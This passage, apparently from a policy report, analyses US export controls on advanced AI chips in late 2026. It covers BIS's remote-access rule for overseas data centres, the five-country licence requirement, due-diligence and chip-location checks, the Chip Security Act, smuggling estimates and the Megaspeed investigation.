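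The halt may not last. Jensen Huang, who returned as chief executive later that month, was still arguing for sales to China in early December, according to ABC News' *Jensen Huang has argued chip sales to China will help the US* (2026). Nvidia could probably resume shipments without applying again, because BIS licences normally last four years and BIS has not announced revoking any of these. Kress spoke only for Nvidia, and AMD did not say in its reply to the records whether its customers had received any of their chips.

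## Licences for renting out computing power

While the US and Chinese governments argued over H200 shipments, Chinese companies could rent American chips in other countries instead of importing them. For example, the New York Times reported that a company called Speedmatrix ran Nvidia chips for Alibaba at a data centre in Johor, Malaysia (cited in Tan, 2026, *Malaysia to put data centres on alert over US-blacklisted firms*).

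### Why renting escaped the controls

Export controls apply to things that cross a border or change hands, and a rented chip does neither. BIS applied this reasoning to cloud computing in opinions issued in 2009 and 2014. It took the same view of software, as Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*. A company that let foreigners run a program on its American server had not exported the program, as long as they could not download it or obtain its code.

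The location of the chips hardly matters for training an AI model. A developer in Shanghai who rents 5,000 chips in Johor can download the finished model and use it as if it had been trained in Shanghai.

BIS addressed chip ownership before renting. In its guidance of 31 May 2026, it confirmed that a Chinese company's foreign subsidiaries need a licence for advanced chips wherever they operate outside the United States. But a Singapore subsidiary that could not buy 5,000 H200s could still rent them from a local operator. BIS also told "bona fide" data centre operators, a term it did not define, that they could keep using and servicing their existing chips "until further notice".

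### What the November 2026 rule controls

The remote access rule, in force since 19 November, regulates the supply of chips but still not the renting of computing power itself. Under the new section 744.24 of the export regulations, a company needs a licence to ship or transfer advanced chips if it knows they are going to a data centre that will provide more than a set amount of computing power to Chinese customers. "Chinese" here means any company that has its headquarters or ultimate parent in a D:5 country or Macau.

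The rule applies to data centres anywhere outside the United States, which BIS calls "overseas data centers". A Chinese company can apparently still rent the same chips if they are in the United States. Wiley's lawyers conclude that BIS has narrowed its old position on cloud computing but not entirely abandoned it.

The requirement also covers servers that contain the chips, and related software and technology. American export rules often exempt foreign-made products that contain only a small share of US content. Morrison Foerster notes that BIS allows no such exemption here, so building the chips into a foreign server does not avoid the requirement.

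#### What the seller has to know

The licence requirement depends on what the seller knows at the time of the transaction. Under the export regulations, "knowledge" includes being aware that something is highly probable, and officials can infer this awareness if a company deliberately avoids finding out. So a chipmaker could not protect itself by declining to ask who an operator's tenants were, especially if the operator advertised to Chinese developers.

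BIS expects chip exporters and data centres to carry out "robust due diligence" on their customers, including checks for any indirect Chinese ownership. An operator also has to include indirect access in its total of computing power, for example when it rents to a reseller in Singapore that rents to a company in Beijing.

BIS's wording may cover more chips than operators expect. It applies to chips "destined for use in data centers" that serve Chinese customers, which seems to include chips those customers will never use. Read literally, it would require a licence for chips ordered for a German hospital if the same data centre already rented too much computing power to Chinese companies. That would give operators a strong reason to serve their Chinese customers from a separate building.

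### The threshold in chips

An operator reaches the limit when the chips it provides to Chinese customers have an aggregate TPP of more than 12 million. For the H200, the calculation is:

12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 ≈ 757.96

An operator can therefore provide 757 H200s without crossing the line, but not 758. For Nvidia's newer B200, the limit is lower:

12,000,000 ÷ 36,000 ≈ 333

An average Malaysian data centre would reach the 758-chip limit using less than 1% of its maximum power demand. At two kilowatts a chip, the rate implied by Soliman's estimate for the Gulf, 758 chips need about 1.5 megawatts. Malaysia's 117 data centres have a combined maximum demand of about 23,500 megawatts, according to Harith Mustaffa's *‘Sudden chill amid a boom’* (2026), or about 200 megawatts each on average.

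The rental threshold is also small compared with what BIS has allowed into China itself. According to the licence records released in November, BIS approved 75,000 Nvidia chips for Alibaba alone, about 99 times the threshold. The threshold only determines when an operator must ask for permission, so BIS could still approve a far larger rental.

Below the line, a Chinese company could train a useful model but would struggle to train a very large one. Suppose it rented 757 H200s and got 40% of their theoretical 16-bit speed, an assumed but fairly ordinary figure. Reaching 10^26 operations, the size at which the Diffusion Rule would have controlled a closed model's weights, would take:

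10^26 ÷ (757 × 989.5 × 10^12 × 0.4) ≈ 334 million seconds, or about 10.6 years

TPP measures speed, though, not the total amount of work. The threshold alone would cover a company that rented 1,000 H200s for a weekend but not one that rented 700 for five years, although the second company would get more than 600 times as many chip-hours. Counting chips is at least simpler than metering every customer's use.

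BIS is less clear about whether the limit applies to each customer separately or to all of them together. It refers in one place to computing power supplied to "companies" headquartered in the restricted countries, and in another to "an entity" headquartered there. An operator could rent 700 H200s to each of ten Chinese companies if the limit is per customer, but a second contract of that size would exceed a combined limit. A cautious operator would therefore count the chips rented to all such customers together.

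### An operator that grows past the line

This example uses an invented Japanese operator with 3,000 H200s in Osaka. Advanced chips need a licence for some destinations, but Japan is not one of them, so the operator bought its chips without one. In January 2027 it has two Chinese customers: a game studio in Shanghai, which rents 300 chips, and the Singapore subsidiary of a Beijing biotechnology company, which rents 250. Later that year the studio expands, and the operator opens a second site in Tokyo, where a Hong Kong bank becomes a customer. The table totals the customers' rentals.

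| Month | What changes | H200s rented to Chinese customers | Aggregate TPP |
|---|---|---|---|
| January | Two customers in Osaka | 550 | 8,707,600 |
| June | The studio rents 200 more | 750 | 11,874,000 |
| September | The bank rents 50 in Tokyo | 800 | 12,665,600 |

The September contract takes the operator over the limit only if Osaka and Tokyo count as "linked data centres". Morrison Foerster describes these as sites networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. If the operator's software moves jobs between the two cities according to which is busier, they probably count as one. If the sites run independently, neither needs a licence because each is under the limit, with 750 chips in Chinese use in Osaka and 50 in Tokyo.

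Many networks fall in between. For example, two sites might share a login system and copy their backups to each other every night but never run a job together. Morrison Foerster names the threshold and the method of adding sites together as key issues for companies to raise with BIS, and suggests that operators with several sites consider separating their Chinese customers from the rest.

The operator needs a licence in September if the sites are linked, even though no chip moves. BIS treats a change from a permitted use to a restricted one as a new transfer, and whoever makes the change has to apply, even if they took no part in the original export. The operator could avoid needing a licence by persuading the studio to give up 43 chips, which would bring the total back to 757.

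#### How BIS reviews the application

In introducing the remote access rule, BIS says it will review these applications case by case, and it does not distinguish between chip models. By contrast, it presumes denial if a Chinese company wants B200s shipped to Shanghai or H200s delivered to its own subsidiary in Singapore. If BIS reviews rentals as described, an application to rent the same company B200s located in Osaka would, oddly, start from a better position than an application to sell it older chips.

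Treating renting more leniently makes some sense, because an operator can cut off a customer who breaks the rules, but nobody can recall a chip once it is in Shanghai. But the Osaka operator can't tell from "case by case" whether BIS would prefer a game studio to a biotechnology company, or 800 chips to 8,000.

#### The exemption for recommender systems

The data centre requirement does not apply to "commercial recommender systems", the software that picks which products or videos to show each user. BIS gives online retailers and social media companies as examples and says these systems do not pose the same security threat. The exemption could cover a lot of computing power, because Chinese companies such as ByteDance run very large recommender systems for customers worldwide.

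The exemption is hard to apply because the same chips can recommend videos in the evening and train a language model overnight. An operator usually knows how many chips a customer has rented but not always what the customer is computing, so it would need the customer's word or some way of checking. A company also has to decide how to treat mixed use, for example whether 5,000 chips that spend a tenth of their time on other work are exempt, partly exempt or not exempt.

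The exemption may spare some Malaysian data centres. Industry sources told Harith Mustaffa that the sector's exposure would vary because Malaysia also hosts cloud services for social media and online shopping.

### Ninety days for existing services

Data centres that were already above the threshold before the rule came out must obtain a licence, not just apply for one, by 17 February 2027 if they want to continue. That gives them 90 days from 19 November. The official limit for deciding an application is also 90 days, not counting any pauses. An operator that applied on the first day could therefore wait the full 90 days and, if BIS refused, have no time left to wind down its contracts.

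BIS says that operators that continue without a licence "face future export restrictions". It could do this by refusing later shipments of chips or by putting the operator on the Entity List. This is an unusual way to enforce a licence requirement, and may reflect a legal difficulty. If the chips arrived lawfully and their use has not changed since, it is hard to identify a new export or transfer for BIS to license.

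That may be part of why Morrison Foerster calls BIS's assertions about earlier deployments contestable. Operators can point to BIS's opinions of 2009 and 2014. An operator that signed a five-year contract with Tencent in 2025 had good reason to believe the contract was legal. BIS could answer that it never promised in those opinions to leave the law unchanged. That answer would justify new limits from November 2026 but not penalties for what happened before then.

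The public can comment on the rule until 19 January 2027. BIS may then clarify what counts as a linked data centre, but existing operators will have to decide whether to apply long before they see any new wording.

### The five countries

Under the second main part of the rule, sellers now need a licence to ship advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whoever will use them. The 12 million threshold does not apply to this requirement, so a seller needs a licence even to supply a Brazilian company with no Chinese customers.

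The exemption for American companies depends on monthly reports. Stan says the exempt companies file them, but Morrison Foerster says the duty falls on whoever exports, reexports or transfers the chips. On Morrison Foerster's reading, Nvidia would report the chips it ships to a Microsoft data centre in Johor.

The exemption does not extend to the separate control on renting to Chinese companies:

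| Operator and location | Licence to receive the chips? | Licence to rent Chinese customers more than 12 million TPP? |
|---|---|---|
| American company in Malaysia | No, if the reports are filed | Yes |
| Malaysian company in Malaysia | Yes | Yes |
| Japanese company in Malaysia | Yes | Yes |
| Japanese company in Japan | No | Yes |

When a country is on the list, its chip designers are also affected. BIS presumes that an advanced logic chip belongs in the strictest category, and it has reduced the ways a factory can overcome that presumption when the designer is in a country that faces a licence requirement. A Singaporean start-up could therefore have more trouble getting its own chip made, even if it never buys chips from Nvidia.

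#### What put them on the list

BIS explains its choice of the five countries by citing a "higher-than-normal risk of diversion" in the rule's summary and an "unacceptable" risk in the background section. These are different tests, since a risk can be above normal and still be acceptable. Neither phrase is tied to a measure, such as the number of chips that inspectors failed to find, or to the steps a government would have to take to get off the list.

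The Megaspeed case may explain four of the names. On 24 November the United States added the Singapore company and six related entities in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand to the Entity List. Ang (2026) reports in *Singapore defends status as a ‘trusted business hub’* that Indonesian officials inspected a Megaspeed subsidiary's premises and found server racks with no processors. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing.

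Brazil does not fit this pattern. In the opinion column *Data center no Brasil*, Souza cites a data centre for ByteDance in the state of Ceará to illustrate why the US government wants to know who uses chips in Brazil. BIS has not given this reason, and it would be an odd one for adding Brazil to the list, because the control on renting to Chinese companies already applies there.

BIS saw a smuggling risk in the UAE as well as in Singapore. Unlisted Emirati companies still need a licence, as Singaporean ones now do, but the UAE had negotiated a way for named local companies to avoid one. That risk alone therefore does not explain why Singapore has no such list.

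The Secretary of Commerce can add more countries after consulting either the Secretary of State or the president's national security adviser. Besides downgrading countries that "tolerate evasion", BIS threatens them with import restrictions. It also says it may temporarily ban exports to foreign companies involved in the evasion.

### Costs and unequal treatment

Malaysia has the most obvious reason to worry about cost. Harith Mustaffa reports that data centres and cloud computing made up RM123.5 billion (about US$30 billion) of the country's approved investment in the first nine months of 2026, or 35.2% of the total. Samuel Tan, a property consultant in Johor, said that investors had not left but had become more selective, and that projects relying heavily on Chinese customers could have trouble getting funding.

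The Megaspeed investigation and the prospect of new controls had unsettled lenders even before BIS released the rule. On 13 November, three days before the release, bankers said that about half of all financing deals for planned Malaysian data centres had stalled, according to Teoh (2026) in *Malaysia says it is working with S’pore, US to curb chip smuggling*.

An unnamed former manager of a Malaysian data centre project was gloomier, telling Harith Mustaffa that up to half of the capacity already signed for in South-east Asia "may not happen". This is one person's estimate, and some of that capacity might never have come into use anyway. The former manager explained that operators reserve more electricity than they are sure to need, often with Chinese clients in mind, because locking in the price can be worth more than the penalty for not using it.

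The exemption for American companies also puts non-American operators at a competitive disadvantage. If an American and a Malaysian operator own neighbouring buildings in Johor and bid for the same bank's business, the American operator can promise a delivery date for its chips. The Malaysian operator has to tell the bank that the date depends on a licence, even if it has never had a Chinese customer. A Japanese or German operator has the same problem.

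The government could defend this by pointing out that American courts and officials can reach an American parent company far more easily than a Malaysian one, which should make the American company less willing to take risks. But where a company is based is only a rough guide to its trustworthiness. A foreign operator cannot improve its position through better security, whereas under the 2024 programme for validated end users it could at least have submitted a security plan and asked for standing approval.

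The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) mainly defends the control on renting as a "logical extension" of an existing rule. Chinese companies already needed a licence to own advanced chips abroad, and a rented chip can train the same military or cyber-espionage model. BIS also says the United States remains committed to spreading its technology for legitimate commercial purposes. The comparison with ownership strongly supports controlling large rentals to Chinese companies, but it is a much weaker justification for the five-country requirement, which also covers buyers with no connection to China.

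Support in Congress also focused on the Chinese rentals. John Moolenaar, who chairs the House Select Committee on the CCP, welcomed the rule in the committee's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026) and said that America's most advanced AI chips were "simply not for sale to our foremost enemy". BIS can still license the rentals, so the rule is less absolute than his statement suggests.

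### How the five governments responded

None of the five governments is known to have refused to cooperate, and several presented themselves as partners against smuggling. Thailand's vice minister for commerce, Kirida Bhaopichitr, said the country was "prepared" for the rule, did not want to be a hub for sending American chips on to China, and would look more closely at data centres. Indonesia said it was reviewing the rule and asking industry about its effects.

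Singapore defended its reputation and began negotiating. Josephine Teo, the minister for digital development and information, said the government would work to keep "trusted access" for legitimate businesses (Ng, 2026, *S’pore studying US chip export restrictions, seeking ‘trusted access’ for legitimate businesses*). Singapore's home affairs ministry had also complained that American investigators did little to help with its own inquiries, despite repeated requests. Cooperation may be one of BIS's criteria for the list, but the two governments disagree about which of them has failed to cooperate.

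CNA's *Singapore, US agree to follow up on arrangements* (2026) reports that by 18 November, Singapore and the United States had agreed to follow up on arrangements for continued access to advanced American technology. If those talks lead to approvals for named companies, Singapore could have a list similar to the UAE's.

Jornal de Brasília's *Governo Lula avalia impacto de restrição dos EUA à importação de chips* (2026) reports that President Lula's government was assessing the impact of the US restriction on Brazil's chip imports. *EUA restringem venda de chips ao Brasil* (Queiroz, 2026) suggests that the rule could affect the federal government's planned purchase of a supercomputer, as well as private data centres that Brazil is encouraging through a programme called Redata. The country requirement is so broad that it could affect a national government buying a machine for its own use,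 which is a very different buyer from a smuggling front.

Malaysia's trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, told data centre operators to comply with the US rules but wanted Washington to clarify the licensing process and how it treats services to third parties. AsiaOne's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026) reports that Johari also said Malaysia had received no evidence of data centre tenants illegally re-exporting chips and that "we cannot simply accuse". After the Entity List additions, the ministry arranged for operators to be told not to host or serve the seven entities.

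On 1 December, Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim told parliament that Malaysia would accept an American condition on where US companies could send chips they produce in Malaysia, but would not accept similar limits on companies from China or elsewhere. The Straits Times' *Malaysia agrees to US chip export rule for American firms* (2026) presents this as agreement to the export rule, but Anwar was talking about chips leaving Malaysian factories, while the November requirement concerns chips arriving at Malaysian data centres. Five days later, Anwar called the restrictions quite worrying but said the situation was under control for now, according to Malaysiakini's *Johari, Amir to assess impact of US chip export restrictions* (2026).

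## Security and reporting conditions, and how they are checked

A company that receives controlled chips usually promises to keep them at an agreed site, block forbidden users, keep records, and let American officials inspect the machines and the records. Those promises are hard to check, because a chip used by a forbidden customer looks like any other from the outside, and the US government has few inspectors abroad.

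The buyers may have influenced the wording. In December 2026 Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter, told congressional investigators that Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, had sent Nvidia draft security conditions for H200 sales to China around the start of the year. According to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Top Five Takeaways From NVIDIA General Counsel Tim Teter’s Transcribed Interview* (2026), a summary by the committee's Republican majority, Teter shared the draft with Alibaba, ByteDance and perhaps other Chinese companies and combined their edits. At Kessler's request, he then explained the companies' position on a call with US agencies. Consulting buyers can reveal conditions that no data centre could meet, but it also lets them try to weaken conditions that would have exposed them. Which edits BIS accepted is not public.

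### What each check can catch

| Check | What goes in | What it can reveal | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer identification | Company papers, payment details, stated use | Customers on a forbidden list | New front companies |
| Ownership tracing | Company registers, shareholder declarations | A Chinese parent behind a foreign subsidiary | Nominee owners, informal control |
| Physical inspection | A visit to the racks | Missing or fake machines | Changes before and after the visit, remote users |
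| Chip inventory | Serial numbers | Chips the operator cannot account for | False entries |
| Access logs | Records of logins and jobs | Unlisted accounts, unexpected use | A reseller's own customers, altered records |
| Outside audit | Access to files, staff and systems | Gaps between procedure and practice | Whatever the operator hides from the auditor |
| Location check | Timed replies from the chip | A chip that is too far away | Who is using the chip |

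Screening customers' names only catches barred buyers who use their own names. In November 2025 the Justice Department charged four people with sending Nvidia chips to China through a Tampa company whose name suggested a real estate business. Checking the lists of barred buyers would not have stopped the sale, but asking why a real estate business needed hundreds of AI chips might have.

Ownership tracing can turn up facts that are hard to interpret. If three unconnected investors in Shanghai each own 30% of a Singapore company, the company is 90% Chinese-owned but may have no ultimate parent in China, so the headquarters test might not apply. In the remote access rule, BIS tells sellers to look for "control" as well as ownership. That would cover investors acting together, but a register rarely records whether they are.

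#### Inspections and inventories

BIS visits some buyers before it approves a licence and others after delivery. The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General groups both under the name end-use checks. An inspector doesn't need to count every chip. Suppose a data centre received 75,000 and secretly sold 1,500 of them, or 2%. If the inspector picks 150 serial numbers at random and asks to see those chips, the chance of finding at least one missing is

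1 − 0.98^150 ≈ 95%.

If the operator had sold only 50 chips, the same sample would have about a 10% chance of detecting the sale. Either way, the inspector has to choose which chips to check, and the operator must not have time to borrow replacements. In China, American officers can visit only by arrangement with the commerce ministry, which makes surprise visits difficult.

Inspectors also need to know that the machines are real. Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026) reports that a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro Computer was indicted in March 2026 for allegedly diverting Nvidia processors to Chinese buyers. *Bill that would mandate AI chip location tracking gains industry support* reports that three people were charged in the case and values the chips at $2.5 billion. Prosecutors allege that the defendants showed auditors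 non-working replica servers.

An inventory check compares the chips the seller shipped with those the operator says it has. Smugglers can defeat this check if it relies on labels. In a Texas case that the Justice Department announced on 8 December 2025, a businessman had pleaded guilty in a smuggling scheme involving at least $160 million of Nvidia H100 and H200 chips. Prosecutors said workers had replaced Nvidia's labels with those of an invented brand. A serial number read electronically from the chip is harder to fake.

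Someone also has to decide how many missing chips should cause concern. Teter indicated that in 2025, being unable to locate up to 50 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips might not have seemed a sign of smuggling. Fifty chips would be only 0.14% of the stock in a data centre with 35,000, where some might be away for repair, but a quarter of the stock at a company with 200. If the tolerance were published, sellers would know when to report missing chips.

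#### Logs and outside audits

Access logs come closest to showing who uses rented chips. If a game studio says it needs 300 chips to run its online games, but all of them run at full load for six weeks and then stop, the studio may have trained a model. But the logs identify accounts rather than people, and an account may belong to a reseller. The operator can also edit its own logs unless it sends copies to someone else as it records them.

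An outside auditor can test whether the operator follows its own procedures, for example by asking for the approval behind 20 randomly chosen accounts. The operator normally pays the auditor and agrees on the scope with them, so an audit may cover building security but not the customer list. The independent laboratory that BIS required for H200 sales in January 2026 tests chips before export and does not visit the buyer.

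### G42's own scheme

G42 calls its compliance system the Regulated Technology Environment. MENA Startup Digest's *G42 Announces Assurance Framework To Secure Advanced US AI Chips* lists physical and digital access controls, staff screening, authorisation procedures, continuous monitoring, logging and segregation. Middle East AI News' *G42 announces assurance framework project for Pax Silica* adds that the controls align with the principles of NIST SP 800-53, the US government's catalogue of security controls. Organisations choose controls from it according to their risks, so this alignment doesn't show which ones G42 adopted or how well they work.

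Two public statements about the system name no independent assessor and give no test result. A company press release, AAP's *G42 Receives U.S. Approval for Advanced AI Chip Exports*, describes the system as "approved under" Commerce Department and BIS guidelines. In April 2026 the State Department acknowledged "progress" on the "already operational" system, according to Bloomberg Government's *US, UAE to ‘Deepen’ AI Export Controls Talks After Joint Meeting* (2026). G42 says the US and UAE governments guided the design, so if their officials also assess the system, they are partly judging their own work.

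G42 also plans what it calls a common operating picture. According to circuit.news' *G42 unveils monitoring system to safeguard U.S.-made AI chips*, the company would build location checks and cryptographic tracking into its data centres to show continuously how they use the chips. Jacob Helberg, a senior State Department official, said the system could be "unprecedented". G42 promises "structured engagement channels" with regulators, which could mean that American officials query the system themselves or that G42 sends them reports. If officials can query it, they could spot a missing chip on the day it vanished; otherwise, the system would be a faster version of the reports that validated end users had to file twice a year.

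The July 2026 rule sets no security conditions for G42's chips, so any duty to run the system must come from unpublished agreements or letters.

### Checking where a chip is

The most discussed technical check uses the time a message takes to travel. A "landmark" server in a known place sends the chip a random number. The chip signs it with a secret key and sends it back, and the server times the round trip. Signals in optical fibre cover about 200 kilometres a millisecond, so

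maximum distance ≈ 200 km × round-trip time in milliseconds ÷ 2.

If a server in Singapore gets a reply from a chip in 3 milliseconds, the chip is within 300 kilometres, which is consistent with a data centre in Johor. A reply over fibre from Shenzhen, about 2,600 kilometres away, would take at least 26 milliseconds. A smuggler can delay a reply, but that only makes the chip seem further away. To make it seem closer, the smuggler would have to extract the chip's key and use it in another machine near the server.

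A slow network can make a chip seem farther away than it is, so one late reply is weak evidence that the chip is in the wrong place. The method is also too coarse to distinguish Singapore from Johor, just across the strait. It can't detect prohibited rentals either, because a chip in Johor gives the same reply whether the customer is in Kuala Lumpur or Beijing.

CSET's *Tracking AI Chips*, a September 2026 report from a Georgetown University research centre, compares tracking methods on verifiability, accuracy, security and repeatability. It favours timed pings, with physical inspections to follow up leads, over inventory software, video inspections and having operators mail in chips. Pings also become cheaper than visits as the number of chips grows. CSET calls the cost "feasible but non-trivial" and warns that the method's serious limitations have received too little attention.

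CSET would let companies try different methods before BIS mandates one. It also wants a single body to be responsible for knowing where each chip should be, even after a resale. Otherwise, a chip could pass through four owners who each assume another is reporting on it. CSET recommends that a third party certified by BIS run the servers, because a chip designer that found its own chips in China might lose a customer by reporting them.

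### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act, which Representative Bill Huizenga introduced in May 2025, would require such checks. Under the version that the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved, the Commerce Department would have up to a year after enactment to require a "chip security mechanism" on exported chips. The mechanism would have to help show whether someone had illegally diverted the chips (quoted in Rehman, 2026, *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*).

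Commerce could choose on-site audits instead of pings under the bill, despite its reputation as a tracking mandate. The House Rules Committee's *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025), an earlier version from July 2025, also accepted periodic certifications from American companies that kept continuous, secure control of their chips. Under that option, Microsoft could have certified its control of the chips in its own data centre in Johor, while a Malaysian competitor would have needed an audit or a ping. A stricter August 2025 amendment on file with the House Rules Committee (2025) would have required a mechanism "that permits location verification" before export.

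The committee approved the Chip Security Act on 26 March 2026. The legislative record at wtfvote.us (*Chip Security Act*) lists a vote of 42 to 0, but Bloomberg Government reported a voice vote. In July, Senator Banks's office expected the bill to be added to the Senate's annual defence bill, which almost always passes (*Chips bills poised for NDAA ride*, 2026). In mid-November it was still one of three chip bills being considered for inclusion, and Rehman expected the final text in December.

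#### Objections and replies

In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the checks "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor, said Nvidia's staff had told him "of course we can do this", according to an interview relayed in Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Nvidia put nothing in writing and did not respond to the outlet that interviewed Foster. Location-tracking companies, which would profit from a mandate, also say the checks are practical.

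Nvidia's slogan on the subject is "No backdoors. No kill switches. No spyware." In reply, *The Chip Security Act*, a document from the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, an advocacy group that supports the bill, says the bill "explicitly forbids" these things. But the clause it quotes only prevents the bill from being "construed as requiring" a mechanism that hinders how a chip works, such as a kill switch. It does not stop a company from adding one voluntarily.

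The Center for AI Safety Action Fund argues that pings don't enable government surveillance. A ping need not reveal what a chip is computing, which would be the most serious privacy concern. But it does reveal where a customer keeps its machines and when they go offline, and a foreign defence ministry might not want an American body to have that record. The group also argues that location checks would let BIS approve more exports, because it could detect diversion afterwards instead of refusing the sale.

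Dunlap, a former BIS agent, argued in Export Compliance Daily (2025) that false positives from chip checks would waste companies' time and that of BIS, which would have to investigate each one. If 1 million chips were each checked monthly and one check in 10,000 gave a false alarm, BIS would have 100 false leads a month. Dunlap thought paperwork and end-use checks were more realistic. Rehman, who has no legal background, wants the bill to go further, because "periodic" audits need not be surprise audits and an operator could fix or hide problems before the visit.

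### How many chips reach China

Nobody has a direct count of smuggled chips. CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, used a probabilistic model to extrapolate from known cases and estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand reached China in 2024, with a median estimate of 140,000.

Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* gives a larger estimate, covering everything through 2025, of 290,000 to 1.6 million H100-equivalents (the H100 is the H200's predecessor and has the same processing speed). The median is 660,000, which is about a third of China's total computing power and three quarters of the 879,868 chips that BIS had approved for China by May 2026.

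Epoch AI, a research group, estimated the number of smuggled chips in two ways. The first estimate starts from a database of alleged diversions in 2024 and 2025, adjusted down for false or exaggerated allegations and up for undiscovered cases. The second starts from the number of dealers in the Chinese market and the volumes they sell. Since every smuggled chip must be both diverted and resold, the two totals should roughly agree, and their ranges overlap substantially. However, both estimates use some of the same sources, so their agreement is less reassuring than it would be if the evidence were fully independent. The correction for undiscovered cases also depends heavily on judgement.

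Trade statistics are a separate sign of possible smuggling. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Epoch AI considers the gap consistent with smuggling worth more than $3 billion. Part of the gap could have innocent causes, such as Malaysian-made servers travelling through a third country, and not every server contains controlled chips. Bureaucracy Times' *Washington Tightens AI Chip Controls in Five Countries, but Enforcement Questions Remain* (2026) notes that BIS gave no country-by-country evidence when it named Malaysia a diversion risk in November 2026.

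#### Malaysia's permit

On 14 July 2025, Malaysia's trade ministry announced that anyone exporting American high-performance AI chips, or moving them through the country, needed a strategic trade permit and had to notify the authorities at least 30 days in advance. This requirement gives Malaysian customs officers legal grounds to stop a shipment and prosecutors a charge to bring. But a smuggler who declares the chips as ordinary computer parts won't apply for a permit, and the requirement doesn't cover chips that stay in Johor but are used by a customer in China. Epoch AI's trade figures combine the periods before and after the requirement took effect, so they cannot show whether it reduced smuggling.

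### The Megaspeed case

Singapore's Megaspeed is the best-known suspected case of chip diversion. According to a joint statement by the Justice and Commerce Departments on 17 November (Department of Justice, 2026), Commerce began investigating the company in 2024 after spotting suspicious activity, and asked Nvidia for its sales records in May 2025. In June, BIS agents and Singaporean police inspected Megaspeed's premises and interviewed its chief executive, Alice Huang. The Justice Department then took over the case as a criminal investigation. The statement does not include the results of the inspection or a figure for diverted chips.

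The more serious claims remain allegations. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) cites reports that Alice Huang helped arrange $12 billion of deals with Nvidia and that some of the chips may have gone to China. Unnamed officials told the New York Times that Teter contacted the BIS investigators in August 2025, saying Kessler had given permission. *Commerce Department's Megaspeed export-control inquiry and its transfer to the Justice Department* (Public Trust Tracker, 2026) adds that, by the same account, the investigators declined a meeting and Kessler told them to handle the case "strictly by the book". Teter has since confirmed asking officials about the investigation. No charges were public on 1 December.

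Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. It says that Alice Huang left in August 2025 and that it has hired outside lawyers to investigate (黃, 2026, *Megaspeed案 美轉刑事調查*). Nvidia's Jensen Huang, who is not related to Alice Huang, told Congress in a prepared statement that, to the best of his knowledge, Megaspeed had not diverted chips to China. The House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Top Five Takeaways From Jensen Huang's Transcribed Interview* (2026) reports that he no longer denied that chip smuggling happens, though this concession was not about Megaspeed. He also could not recall how many chips Nvidia had sold Megaspeed or what checks Nvidia had made.

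Accounts differ on when Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed. The company and the joint statement say June 2025, but Teter testified to ordering the block in October. Teter also indicated that Nvidia may not have mentioned the block to the server makers that distribute its products in South-east Asia. If so, Megaspeed could have kept buying servers containing Nvidia chips from them.

Nvidia replies that it acted without a formal warning. *‘Troubling and potentially telling’* (Gioino, 2026) quotes the company as saying that Megaspeed was not then on the Entity List or the subject of an "is informed" letter, which BIS uses to tell a seller that it needs a licence for a particular customer. 黃 notes that Megaspeed was still not on the list when the two departments issued their joint statement on 17 November 2026, about two years after the investigation began. Officials may have kept it off the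 list to avoid alerting the suspects, but sellers had no formal instruction to stop in the meantime. On 30 November, Nvidia announced larger export control and national security programmes (Dille, 2026, *Nvidia announces expanded export control and national security programs*).

### Inspectors and chips

BIS had 585 funded positions for all its work in fiscal year 2024, according to the GAO, the audit office of Congress. Axios (2025) reported that BIS had only 12 export control officers overseas in June 2025, with a plan for 30. The Heritage Foundation's *The $122 Million That Can Protect America’s Technological Edge* found them in only nine places, with one officer covering all of South-east Asia and Australia. If that officer had visited one data centre a week, Malaysia's 117 alone would have taken more than two years.

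BIS reported about 1,500 end-use checks worldwide in fiscal year 2023, covering goods of every kind. In the released records, it approved enough chips for China to average about 73,000 for each of the 12 officers. That average overstates the officers' workload in China, because many of the chips never shipped and one visit can cover thousands, but it also leaves out chips in Malaysia, the Gulf and elsewhere.

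BIS asked Congress for $450 million for fiscal year 2027, up from $235 million, according to Mondaq. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg report that the request includes 290 more enforcement agents and 40 more officers abroad. The November 2026 rule also adds work, because BIS must now review licences for five more countries and read exporters' monthly reports.

By the government's count, prosecutors under the Trump administration have charged 17 people in six chip-smuggling investigations. BIS penalties for all export violations rose from $16 million in 2024 to $324 million in 2025, according to Torres Trade Law, and Kessler said that administrative penalties had already doubled again in 2026. These totals cover goods of every kind, so they are a poor measure of how much chip smuggling BIS has punished. For example, a recent $252 million settlement was with Applied Materials, which sells chip-making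 equipment rather than AI chips. The maximum civil fine is about $374,000 per violation or twice the value of the deal. A BIS official quoted in Free Press Journal's *US Goes All-In On Export Controls, Bigger Fines, Tougher Enforcement* considers that too low to deter smugglers.

Congress may also pay insiders to report violations. According to CongressDocket's *Stop Stealing our Chips Act*, the Senate passed a bill in May 2026 to reward and protect whistleblowers who bring evidence to BIS, and sent it to the House. A data centre technician could report a forbidden customer that an inspector counting chips would miss.

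## Appeals by refused and removed recipients

BIS can keep a company from getting chips by refusing a licence, leaving an application undecided, revoking a licence, or taking the company off an approved list. How a company can respond depends on which of these BIS did and whether the company is the seller or the buyer. A seller that applied for an ordinary licence has the clearest rights.

### The seller's appeal

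Suppose the seller that wants to ship 10,000 H200s to a Chinese cloud provider receives a notice of intent to deny dated 1 March. The seller has until 21 March to respond. Unless BIS changes its mind, the refusal becomes final on 15 April, and the seller has until 30 May to appeal.

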